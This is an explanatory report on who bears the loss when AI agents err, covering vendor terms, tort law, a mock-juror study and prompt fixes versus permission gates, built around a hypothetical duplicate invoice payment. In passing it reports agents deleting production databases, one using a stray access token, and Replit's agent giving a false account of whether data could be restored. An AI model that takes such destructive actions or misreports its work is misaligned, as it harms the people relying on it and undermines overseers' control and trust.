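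Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages in the same week. The Washington Sun reported that bank chief executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) had told Congress that AI-driven patches were to blame. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini (2026) that badly implemented software patches were linked to the bank outages and to one in an internal NSA communications system. Officials ruled out a coordinated cyberattack, according to Forlini's article, *'A failure of implementation': AI played a key role in some outages*.

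AI contributed to this, but not in the way people feared. New models find security flaws much faster than before, and companies rush to patch them before attackers can use them. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, told Forlini that whoever approves a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". The invoice reviewer is in a similar position.

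Forlini finds it hard to divide responsibility between the humans and the AI. The staff may not have vetted the patches properly, the AI may have overstated the danger, or managers may have pushed for speed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance does not consider the outages a failure of implementation. He compares them to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which disrupts traffic but is better than a collapse.

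The early suspicion of AI resembles the extra blame that participants in the taxi experiment gave the self-driving car before seeing the evidence. In November, however, most of the public evidence was secondhand, from a senator's staff and a newspaper's account of what banks and the NSA had told Congress. A bank also has a reason to blame a hurried repair rather than an intruder, since a repair would worry its customers less.

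### What the public accounts leave out

Nearly everyone who described these incidents had a stake in how they were explained. Amazon sells Kiro to its cloud customers and planned about 200 billion dollars of capital spending for 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Quinn observes that AWS usually describes an outage in a short notice, but Amazon published two rebuttals within three weeks once newspapers mentioned AI. Quinn earns his living by commenting and advising on AWS, and his newsletter appeals to readers partly because it criticizes AWS sharply. The Financial Times relied partly on Amazon employees, who may prefer to blame the tool or the job cuts instead of their colleagues.

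Masad's admission cost Replit a refund and let it present a safer product. Crane had to answer to his own customers and had possible legal claims to prepare, so it suited him if the vendors were at fault. Railway used its account of the deletion to promote its own AI agent and its service for connecting other companies' agents. Landymore says it is unclear whether Meta wanted to downplay its incident out of embarrassment or emphasize it to advertise its AI. Fifteen state attorneys general had pressed OpenAI for more details before it published its report, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI made a serious admission by calling the intrusion a "warning shot," but it also showed customers how capable its models are.

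The agents' own explanations are weak evidence. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to be skeptical of the details because some of them come from the chatbot. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked when database queries came back empty, but it had also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore his data. A model asked to explain a deletion will usually produce an explanation, whether or not it describes the actual cause.

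A clerk questioned about a duplicate payment may also give a false answer, but the employer can ask follow-up questions about what the clerk remembers and compare the answers with what colleagues saw. With an agent, logs are more reliable than its own answers. Railway's account confirms the command, the token and the deletion without relying on anything the agent wrote afterwards, but it cannot confirm the agent's stated reason for sending the command.

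These cases also don't show whether agents make such errors more often than people. Amazon said it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents were more common with AI tools, but it gave no data that would let outsiders check, according to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. Outsiders would need to know how many changes engineers made with and without AI, and how many of each went wrong.

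The sample is also skewed toward large companies and customers who complained in public. Lemkin and Crane wanted people to know what happened, and newspapers follow Amazon and Meta closely. A small company whose agent pays an invoice twice has little reason to tell anyone, and the manager and the reviewer may settle the matter privately.

The press accounts of the Amazon and Meta incidents do not mention any discipline for the engineers involved, whereas the lawyers and the reporter lost their jobs over invented citations and quotations. The accounts also do not quote the engineer at each company who followed the advice, so outsiders cannot tell what those two could have checked, how much time they had, or whether their colleagues usually followed the same tool's advice.

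## What do vendors' contracts say about who bears the loss?

Crane blamed his vendors for the loss of PocketOS's data and contacted lawyers. How much a customer can recover depends mostly on the terms it accepted when it opened its account. A company may have to bear the loss even if it concludes that its vendor was entirely at fault. In the invoice case, the company can recover the 48,000 dollars only if it has a claim against the agent's vendor, and four clauses in the vendor's standard terms usually determine whether it does.

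### The four clauses

Vendors' contracts disclaim nearly all warranties, which are promises about a product's quality. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service* for business customers, Anthropic offers its services "as is" and does not promise that outputs are accurate, complete or free of errors. OpenAI promises business customers that its service will match its documentation in all material respects, and disclaims all other promises about performance.

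Vendors also make the customer responsible for checking what the AI produces. Anthropic's business customers must judge whether outputs suit their purpose, with human review where appropriate, "before using or sharing Outputs". OpenAI's customers are "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". The customer in these clauses is the company, and neither vendor specifies which employee should check the outputs. The finance manager decides who reviews the payments and how much time that person gets.

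Anthropic and OpenAI both cap their liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, however much the customer lost. They also exclude some kinds of loss entirely, including lost profits and indirect or consequential damages. Anthropic's exclusions cover lost data, which was the main harm in the PocketOS case, and apply even if Anthropic was negligent or could have foreseen the loss. OpenAI lifts its cap for willful misconduct and for gross negligence, meaning carelessness far worse than the ordinary kind. These OpenAI clauses are in the May 2025 text of its agreement. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, shows the 12-month cap and the exclusion of indirect damages in the current version, dated January 1, 2026, and also quotes the exception for gross negligence.

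An indemnity is a promise to defend the other party against claims by outsiders and to pay what the outsiders win. Anthropic and OpenAI indemnify business customers only against intellectual property claims, such as copyright claims. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude claims over outputs if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. Neither indemnity would help a company whose agent had wrongly rejected a job applicant, or the company in the invoice case, because no outsider is suing in that case.

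### What studies of the terms found

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 documents covering nine AI coding tools as of February 2026. Two researchers read them independently and coded the clauses on ownership, liability, data and automated use. The providers generally gave users rights to the output and left them responsible for whether it was correct and legal. They differed more in how much legal risk they passed on.

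Cursor's terms of January 13, 2026 require users to "defend and indemnify Anysphere", the company that makes Cursor, against claims arising from unauthorized use, legal violations or content they submitted. Replit warns in its terms of August 8, 2025 that AI-generated code "may be erroneous or incomplete", and requires users to indemnify it for "any loss or damage incurred by Replit as a result of your use". Vendors can offer more than their contracts require, as Replit did when it promised Lemkin a refund, but customers can't count on it.

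Treude mainly criticizes these documents for treating anything an agent does as the user's own act. That made sense when a programmer accepted or rejected each suggested line of code, but it makes less sense when an agent plans and carries out a long task. Treude proposes recording separately who started a task, approved the plan, made the change and released it. In the invoice case, this would separate the operator's instruction, the agent's payment command and the reviewer's approval, all of which are the customer's responsibility under the standard terms.

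Treude's comparison mixes consumer and business terms. Treude reports that Anthropic caps its liability at the fees paid or $100, whichever is greater, but that figure comes from Anthropic's consumer terms.

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) looked only at consumer terms. They used 59 questions to analyze November 2025 copies of the terms for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek. All six providers made users liable for outputs, and none accepted liability or explained how users could control what the model produced. Providers add their own instructions to each prompt and filter the results, so a user who gets a bad output can only "change inputs and hope for the best".

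Pandit and colleagues argue that such terms may be unfair under European Union law, which restricts contract terms that create a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Their argument doesn't bind courts, and the rules they rely on protect consumers, so a company that bought an agent to pay its invoices would need a different argument.

### Consumer terms at work

The terms that apply can depend on the type of account rather than the type of work. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Code and Cowork, two of its agent products, when people use them through an individual plan. Under the *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the person who signed up is the customer, is responsible for "all Actions" the software takes, and agrees to indemnify Anthropic for claims arising from the software's use.

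Suppose the operator in accounts payable connects an agent to the payment system through a personal subscription. The operator, not the company, is then the party to the contract. Anthropic's consumer terms exclude all damages, including direct damages, and cap any that a court might still allow. If the agent paid the invoice twice, the operator could therefore recover very little to pass on to the employer.

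The caps below assume that the customer has paid the same fee for at least a year. The figure for Google's cap comes from Loyal Agents, a project that proposes duties of loyalty for AI agents and compared four providers' terms in April 2026.

| Terms | Cap on what the vendor pays | Example fee per month | Most the customer could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | 12 months' fees | $1,500 | $18,000 |
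| OpenAI, business | 12 months' fees, with exceptions such as gross negligence | $1,500 | $18,000 unless an exception applies |
| Anthropic, business, beta features | 12 months' fees or $1,000, whichever is less | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| OpenAI, business, beta features | No liability | $1,500 | Nothing |
| Anthropic, consumer | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $20 | $120 |
| Google, consumer | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | $20 | $240 |

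Vendors offer beta features for testing before they are finished. Anthropic's limit on compensation for beta features is in its *Service Specific Terms*, which businesses accept along with the main agreement. A finance manager who switches on a new payment feature a few months before it is finished could therefore give up 17,000 dollars of possible compensation without noticing.

### Terms written for agents

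Vendors wrote many of their standard clauses for software that produces text, and some have since added rules about actions. Under the agent section of OpenAI's service terms, updated on November 13, 2026, customers decide what access and authority to give agents and are "responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf". Customers must provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences. They are also responsible for transactions agents make for them, and must promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. Prompt reporting would not have helped the company in the invoice case, because the supplier was already bankrupt when someone noticed the duplicate.

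Docker (2026), which sells tools for building and running software, defines an AI agent as "autonomous or semi-autonomous software code performing operations on behalf of the User". Its definition of output includes both the content an agent generates and the actions it performs. The customer has to decide which files and network addresses an agent may reach, and has to manage its keys and credentials.

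Docker also disclaims liability for an agent's actions "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable", according to PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'*. PromptArmor sells alerts about changes in vendors' terms, so it has a reason to make them sound alarming, but it quotes the clauses. It also quotes JPMorgan Chase's terms, which make people who use an agent on its website responsible for the agent's errors even if it "exceeds the authority you gave it". If the invoice agent had paid through a bank's website with similar terms, the company could have had trouble recovering its money from the bank as well as the vendor.

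People are normally blamed for an accident only if they could have foreseen it, but under Docker's clause the customer bears the loss even if no one could have. These contracts determine who pays but not who was at fault, so a manager who takes "the customer is responsible" to mean that the reviewer was at fault is misreading them.

### What happens to the 48,000 dollars

If the company pays 1,500 dollars a month for the accounts-payable agent, a cap like Anthropic's would limit its recovery to 12 months' fees, or 18,000 dollars. The company would lose at least 30,000 of the 48,000 dollars even if it won every argument. If it had bought the agent only four months before the error, the cap would be 6,000 dollars. With a full 12 months of fees, the cap would cover the whole loss only if the fee were at least 4,000 dollars a month.

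The company would first have to show that the vendor broke a promise, which is difficult when the vendor sold the agent "as is". According to *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, a vendor's disclaimers often relieve it of responsibility when an agent wrongly authorizes a supplier payment, and the customer may bear the whole loss even if it configured the agent correctly. The company would have a better case if the vendor's documentation described a check for duplicate invoices and the vendor had promised, as OpenAI does, that its service matches the documentation.

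The company would also have to show that its loss was direct. Roughly, a direct loss is the natural result of the broken promise, while an indirect loss depends on the customer's particular circumstances. When a payment agent pays twice, the missing money looks like a natural result. But the vendor could argue that suppliers normally return duplicate payments, and that the company lost 48,000 dollars only because this supplier went bankrupt. If that argument succeeded, the company would recover nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI both require binding arbitration for such disputes, and the cost of bringing a claim could use up much of an 18,000-dollar award.

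The company that sold the agent may be in a similar position. It probably rents the model from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, so if it agreed to repay the 48,000 dollars, it would face the same kind of disclaimers when it tried to recover the money from the developer.

### Who controls what the agent does?

Vendors have a reasonable argument for these terms. They sell the same service to companies that use it to draft emails and to companies that let it move money, and they may not know how much damage each customer has allowed it to do. In the invoice case, the finance manager chose the 50,000-dollar limit. A vendor required to repay every such loss would have to charge cautious customers for the risks that others take.

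The customer also has little control over the model. Clifford Chance argues that the vendor largely controls whether an agent stays within the permissions the customer has set, while the customer bears the consequences if it doesn't. Without explicit rights in the contract, the customer may be unable to see the agent's logs, suspend it in real time or get the vendor's help with an investigation. Faegre Drinker, another law firm, notes in *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) that software vendors can typically audit their customers, but customers cannot audit the vendors' systems. Both firms advise companies on contracts and benefit if clients think the standard ones are inadequate, but their description matches the clauses that Anthropic and OpenAI publish.

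The vendors' argument is more convincing about the size of the loss, which the manager's limit allowed, than about its cause. Whether the agent would recognize an invoice it had paid a week earlier depended partly on how the vendor had built it, and the company may have been able to find that out only by testing. A fairer contract might make the vendor liable when an agent exceeds its permissions or skips a check that the vendor advertised, and the customer liable for losses that a sensible limit would have prevented.

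On PromptArmor's reading, Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, remains liable for defects in its agent features, for its own gross negligence or misconduct, and for breaking its explicit obligations. Its customers must review and approve the agents' actions, and must indemnify Splunk for claims that arise because they failed to.

### A human from outside the company

A company can also hire an outsider to process its invoices, and what it can recover for mistakes then depends largely on who supervises the work. A staffing agency usually promises to supply a suitable person, whom the client supervises. Agencies commonly refuse liability for that person's mistakes, especially in handling money, unless they have agreed to it in writing. An outsourcing firm supervises its own staff and takes responsibility for their performance. According to Faegre Drinker, it does so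 through warranties, indemnities and service-level agreements, which set measurable standards for the work.

| Who processes the invoice | Who directs the work | Usual promise | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own clerk | The company | Reasonable care, with little means to repay | The company |
| A temporary clerk from an agency | The company | A suitable person | The company |
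| An outsourcing firm | The firm | Work that meets agreed standards | The firm, up to any cap in its contract |
| An AI agent on standard software terms | The company through its prompt and permissions, the vendor through the model | That the software will be available | The company, less whatever it can recover under the cap |

A company that buys an agent in order to stop supervising invoices gets a contract closer to a staffing agency's than to an outsourcing firm's, though it may expect the latter. Unlike a staffing agency's client, it has no temporary clerk to ask why a payment went out. Faegre Drinker considers the gap most serious when agents make payments to third parties.

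Insurance probably wouldn't help much in either case. Companies commonly insure against theft and fraud by employees, but an accidental duplicate payment is neither. General liability insurance mainly covers injury to other people and damage to their property, so it would not normally cover a company's own mistaken payment. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to those policies, but these matter more for claims by outsiders than for a duplicate payment.

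An outsourcing firm often carries professional liability insurance, which covers clients' losses from its errors, so clients may recover more than the firm could pay on its own. An AI vendor may carry the same insurance, but the insurer pays only what the vendor owes, which may be nothing under an "as is" contract. Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI errors. Before relying on one, the company would need to check that it covers the company's own losses, not only claims by others.

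### Vendors that accept more

Faegre Drinker suggests two ways to close the gap. In one, the vendor runs the agent and sells the finished work, as an outsourcing firm would. The vendor stays responsible for quality, whether a person or an agent processed the invoice. In the other, the customer still buys software, but the contract sets targets for things like error rates and turnaround time. Faegre Drinker also wants customers to count the time they spend reviewing the agent's work when they calculate what it saves. For the invoice agent, a ledger search before every approval could use up the savings.

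These are proposals. Faegre Drinker describes most agent contracts as ordinary software agreements with few or no changes. Clifford Chance expects vendors to offer better terms as more companies adopt agents, as happened with online software. For now, it thinks customers can get stronger warranties, higher caps and audit rights mainly when they spend a lot or have a valuable relationship with the vendor. A company paying 1,500 dollars a month for an off-the-shelf agent would probably have to accept the standard terms, and its best protection would be a lower payment limit.

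Loyal Agents points out that a company selling an agent can accept duties to its customers even if the developer of the underlying model does not. The paper found no such commitment in the consumer terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI.

Some vendors, particularly of customer-service agents, charge for each result instead of a monthly fee. Under this outcome-based pricing, a vendor earns nothing when its agent fails, so it has a reason to improve the agent, but it doesn't necessarily pay for the damage. At 400 payments a day and 20 working days a month, a monthly fee of 1,500 dollars comes to about 19 cents per payment. If the vendor instead charged 19 cents for each correct payment and nothing for a wrong one, the duplicate payment would cost the vendor 19 cents and the company 48,000 dollars.

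## Whom does the law hold at fault when the agent cannot be?

A vendor's contract binds only the company that accepted it, so it doesn't settle who is liable to outsiders the agent harms. Suppose the duplicate 48,000-dollar payment leaves the company's account short, and a small printing firm doesn't get the 20,000 dollars it is owed. While sorting this out, whoever handles the payments confuses the printing firm with the supplier that was paid twice, and tells a credit agency that the printing firm bills its customers twice. The printing firm then loses an order that would have earned it 30,000 dollars.

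The company owes the unpaid 20,000 dollars, usually with interest, whether a clerk or an agent caused the delay, because a debt doesn't depend on anyone's fault. The contract doesn't cover false reports, so the printing firm has to sue in tort for the lost order. In that claim, it matters whether a person or software sent the report.

### The employer pays for the clerk's wrong

If a clerk sent the report carelessly, the printing firm can recover from the company even if the company hired, trained and supervised the clerk well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The printing firm has to show that the clerk did wrong in the course of the job, but not that the company did anything wrong. The company can rarely defend itself by showing that the clerk broke its instructions, since a clerk who reports a supplier without the required approval is still doing the company's work. The clerk is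 also liable.

When several parties share the fault, an American jury often assigns each a percentage, and courts add the employee's share to the employer's. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Spencer v. Johnson*, a 2021 Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19 percent on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. The combined 64 percent put the employer above the state's 60 percent threshold, beyond which the injured person can collect the whole award from one defendant.

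### Software has no wrong to pass on

Vicarious liability holds one legal person responsible for another's wrong. Because software is not a legal person, it owes nobody a duty of care, so when an AI agent sends a false report, there may be no wrong for which the organization can be vicariously liable.

In the Pennsylvania case, if software had done the employee's part, the jury would have had to divide the 19 points among the others. A proportional division would have raised the employer's share from 45 to about 56 percent, which is below the threshold, so the employer would have been better off with software.

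Some writers want courts to treat an agent like an employee. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that AI agents are "agents of the person or organization that deploys them", and that a company would be liable for errors by human writers it hired for the same work. Nguyen and colleagues add that equal treatment might discourage companies from replacing staff with software, because a company could no longer blame a loss on the software's autonomy.

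It is hard to choose a standard for judging an agent's errors. A court compares a clerk with a reasonable clerk. An agent may make fewer errors than any clerk and still make one that no clerk would, so it could fail a comparison with clerks but pass one with other software.

According to PYMNTS, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the deployer authorized the agent's conduct. That test could be easier on companies than the rule for employees. If the prompt included "never contact a credit agency", the company could argue that it had not authorized the report. That argument would normally fail if a clerk had made the report.

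### Carelessness by the company or its staff

The printing firm can instead look for a person who was careless. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarizes the state's general rule as making people responsible for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care". The manager may have let the agent write to outsiders without approval, or the operator may have approved the report without reading it. Both are employees, so the company is vicariously liable for them. The printing firm's lawyer therefore has a reason to look for a careless person involved with the agent, and the operator could end up in Elish's moral crumple zone even though the company pays.

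The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued, but the page it linked to ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

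Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal summarized this argument as implying that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", a phrase that later accounts often attribute to the airline. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called the argument "a remarkable submission" and wrote that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The argument would have been no better if an employee had given the advice by phone.

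Rivers, however, applied the ordinary law of negligence rather than making Air Canada automatically liable, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He did not say what testing would have been enough, and Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the wrong answer seems to have counted as evidence of carelessness. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. The ruling does not bind other courts.

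Since January 1, 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the concern is that a company might try to present its AI as an independent cause of the harm, which can sometimes let a tort defendant escape liability.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It creates no new liability, so the printing firm would still have to prove that someone was careless. The company could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the report, a legal version of Matthias's argument. It could also ask the court to assign some of the fault to the vendor, but not to the agent.

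### When a court treats the output as the company's own

A court can also treat what the software produces as the company's own act, without asking who supervised it. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes how a regional court in Munich did this to Google on May 28, 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results, had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. According to the headnotes to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the summaries are Google's own content, so Google could not rely on the legal protections for hosts and search engines.

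The printing firm's complaint is much like the publisher's. But the Munich court granted an interim injunction, and German courts can order someone to stop a false statement without finding that anyone was careless, though damages are a separate matter. Google has said it will appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026).

Perplexity, an AI company, sells a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon won a preliminary order blocking it, but the US federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order in August 2026. The court found that Amazon was unlikely to prove a breach of the anti-hacking laws because the user accessed Amazon's computers with the help of Perplexity's tool, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes",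 in a passage that the law firm ZwillGen quotes. The court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

If courts carried this reasoning into tort, the company that gave the agent its task, not the vendor, would count as the sender of the report. But the judges warned against reading the decision so broadly, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog.

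A vendor can still be liable for how its customers use its software. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a seller of hiring software, on the theory that its tools acted as the employers' agent. The court did not find in that decision that Workday had discriminated.

Contract law has its own rules for mistaken transactions. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, imagine a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. The buyer may be able to escape the contract if, among other conditions, the seller knew or had reason to know of the mistake. A supplier that receives 48,000 dollars twice for one invoice has reason to know. The company therefore has a good claim to recover the second payment, but a bankrupt supplier can't repay it.

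### Defective products

People injured by a defective product can often sue its maker without proving carelessness. No American state has enacted such a rule for AI products, according to Nguyen and colleagues, but the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product. The directive covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, and member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

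Under the directive, a vendor would owe an injured person the same amount even if a reviewer at the deploying company had missed the error, because a third party's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes. The injured person's own fault can reduce it. Vendors also can't limit by contract what they owe the injured person, and a company that builds an agent for its own use counts as the manufacturer.

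A maker can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The maker of Matthias's elevator would probably try this defense. It might not succeed, because courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective.

None of this helps the printing firm, because only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of data they don't use for work. A lost order doesn't qualify, and PocketOS could not have claimed for its deleted data either.

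### Colorado's split between developers and deployers

Colorado replaced its original AI Act in May 2026, according to the National Law Review. From January 1, 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that materially influences decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. When someone sues over discrimination in such a decision, the court must divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to.

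Suppose the company also bought an agent to screen job applicants, and the agent unlawfully rejected older people. The company and the vendor would each bear a share of the liability. A contract clause requiring the company to cover the vendor's share would generally be void.

People can request meaningful human review after a decision goes against them, as far as that is commercially reasonable, and the bill also defines that review. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision and look at the primary evidence instead of defaulting to the software's output. An operator with nine seconds for each payment would not meet that standard. But the bill does not apply to supplier payments or to a report about a printing firm.

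### How mock jurors moved the AI's share

In November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues tested what jurors do when they would like to blame the AI. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 199 Americans on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants first learned three simplified tests for legal fault: whether a party had failed to take reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether it was foreseeable.

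Each participant then judged two of four stories about unintended harm. In one, neighbors who own a restaurant and an electronics store share a website server. The restaurant owner gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix a slow website. The AI deletes old data without asking, most of it belonging to the electronics store, and the store loses $100,000. The store owner managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups.

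Participants first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that developed and ran it. Nguyen and colleagues call that company the deployer, but it corresponds to the vendor in the invoice case. Participants then learned that the AI was not a legal person and could bear no fault, and redivided the fault among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one. The AI received some fault in 37 percent of the answers about the deleted data but in only 10 percent of those about a weight-loss plan, where it had given a sensible warning. One participant gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for the deletion and put no separate blame on the vendor, reasoning that the vendor "wasn't directly involved". Participants who see more of a mind in the AI systems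 they use gave the AI only slightly more fault, if any.

Blame leakage, as the researchers call it, depends on where the AI's share of the blame should go. They explain this with three participants who gave the same first answer to a story about a leaked manuscript. The last column assumes a loss of $100,000, a rule that deducts the victim's share, and defendants who can pay.

| Answer | Victim | Vendor | User | AI | Victim recovers |
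|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | | $90,000 |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | | $88,000 |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | | $75,000 |

Participant A moved the AI's whole share to the vendor. Participant B kept the other three shares in the same proportions, dividing each by the remaining 85 percent. Participant C cut the vendor's share and raised the victim's and the user's.

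Under the absolute measure, only A's answer is correct, and both B's and C's count as leakage. Fault leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had assigned fault to the AI, or 73 percent. The leaked fault went to the user alone in 31 answers, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. Under the proportional measure, B's answer is also acceptable and only C's counts as leakage. Fault then leaked in 26 of 95 answers, or 27 percent. This measure excludes two answers that had assigned all the fault to the AI, which left no proportions to keep. Both measures ignore small changes.

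The proportional measure better shows whether people shift blame unfairly. Someone who removes one party and keeps the others' shares in proportion has not singled anyone out for extra blame, and American courts usually use the same method to divide the share of a defendant who can't pay. The absolute measure assumes that the vendor should answer for everything the AI does.

That assumption doesn't suit the invoice case. If an agent is like an employee, its employer is the company that gave it the work, which corresponds to the user in the study. Moving the AI's fault to the user would then be correct, and only shifts to the victim would count as leakage. Those shifts make up 40 of the 97 answers on the absolute measure and 13 of 95 on the proportional one.

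In the last part of the study, participants also learned how their percentages would turn into money. Some learned rules with a sharp cutoff, for example that a victim with half the fault gets nothing. Few changed their findings to get around a cutoff. Those who knew of a cutoff crossed it in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 answers from participants who had not heard of it. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent and repeated essentially the same reasons.

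Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely let a victim collect the whole award from any careless developer or user. This would help a victim when fault leaks to a user who can't pay, but not in the 23 answers in which fault leaked only to the victim.

The sample is small for such fine distinctions. With 95 answers, the 27 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points, and some participants gave more than one of those answers. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it, so those who did probably read more carefully than an average jury. They heard no lawyers and did not deliberate. They also had to assign the AI a share before that option was removed, while real jurors usually never see the AI on the verdict form.

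To place fault near the legal cutoffs, the researchers also made most of the victims in the stories partly careless. A printing firm that did nothing wrong would probably be assigned less of the AI's share of the fault. None of the stories included an employee who was supposed to check the AI.

### The printing firm's claim for the lost order

| Basis of the claim | What the printing firm must show | Prospects |
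|---|---|---|
| A clerk sent the report | The clerk was careless at work | Good |
| An agent sent it and an employee should have stopped it | A particular operator, reviewer or manager was careless | Depends on what that employee could see and how much time there was |
| An agent sent it and the company set it up badly | The company did not take reasonable care, as in the Air Canada case | Fair, if nobody tested what the agent tells outsiders |
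| The report counts as the company's own statement | The agent was working for the company and the report was false | Plausible for an order to stop, untested for damages |
| The agent was a defective product under the EU directive | A personal injury, or damage to private property or data | None, because the claimant is a business |

The printing firm needs to prove one careless act if a clerk made the error, but if an agent made it, the firm may need to learn who wrote the prompt, who approved the messages and what the company tested. The company holds most of those records. The firm could also sue the vendor, which has no contract with the firm and can't use the terms its customer agreed to against it. But the firm would have to show that the vendor owed it a duty, and courts are often reluctant to find one when the only harm is lost money.

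If the report was false and nobody checked it, the company will probably have to pay. The grounds still matter to its staff. A court might find that the company let an untested agent write to credit agencies, which would concern the manager's decision, or that the operator approved the report unread, which would put the operator's name in the judgment. The printing firm would collect the same 30,000 dollars either way, so its lawyer has good reason to argue both.

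## Does a better prompt stop the error from happening again?

After an agent pays an invoice twice, the quickest response is a prompt fix, which changes only the agent's instructions. An operator can add "never pay the same invoice twice" in a minute, without a budget or help from the vendor. A system change alters something else, such as the agent's permissions, its tools, the review steps or the model it runs on, and usually takes longer.

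### What a prompt does

A language model writes its output, including the commands an agent carries out, in small pieces. For each piece, the model calculates how likely various continuations are, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. The prompt is part of that text, so adding a rule to it makes some commands more likely and others less likely. But the rule can't block a command, because nothing in this process checks the finished command against it. As a result, the same agent may hold an invoice in one run and pay it in the next.

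Permissions operate outside the model. If the manager's limit is 50,000 dollars, the payment system rejects a payment of 60,000, whatever the model writes. Engineers can enforce more complicated rules with a gate, a small program that checks each command before it runs. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, built gates for a simulated airline's customer-service agent. The booking software would cancel any reservation, and the airline's cancellation rules existed only in the agent's instructions. One gate looked up the fare, timing and insurance, and rejected cancellations the rules did not allow.

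In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) compared a gate with a one-page file of written rules for coding agents. Agents tried to do something forbidden in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. Two of the five attempts came from runs in which the agent had the rules file. Five attempts are too few to show whether the file made them rarer.

A block also has to cover every route, including stray access tokens like the one PocketOS's agent found.

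### Three causes of a duplicate payment

Whether a prompt fix will help depends on why the agent paid twice.

| Cause | In the invoice case | What a prompt fix can do | A system change that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction was missing or ambiguous | The prompt forbids paying an invoice twice but does not mention that a duplicate can have a new reference number | A lot: define a duplicate by supplier, amount and date | Software that compares the same details |
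| The instruction was clear and the agent did not follow it | The prompt requires a ledger search before every payment, and the agent skipped it | Make the search more likely | A gate that rejects payments without a search |
| The agent was wrong about the facts | The agent searched a ledger that did not yet include last week's payment | Little, unless another record has the payment | Access to an up-to-date ledger |

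All three causes produce the same second payment. To tell them apart, the operator has to read the prompt, look in the log for a ledger search and see what the search returned.

### Missing or outdated instructions

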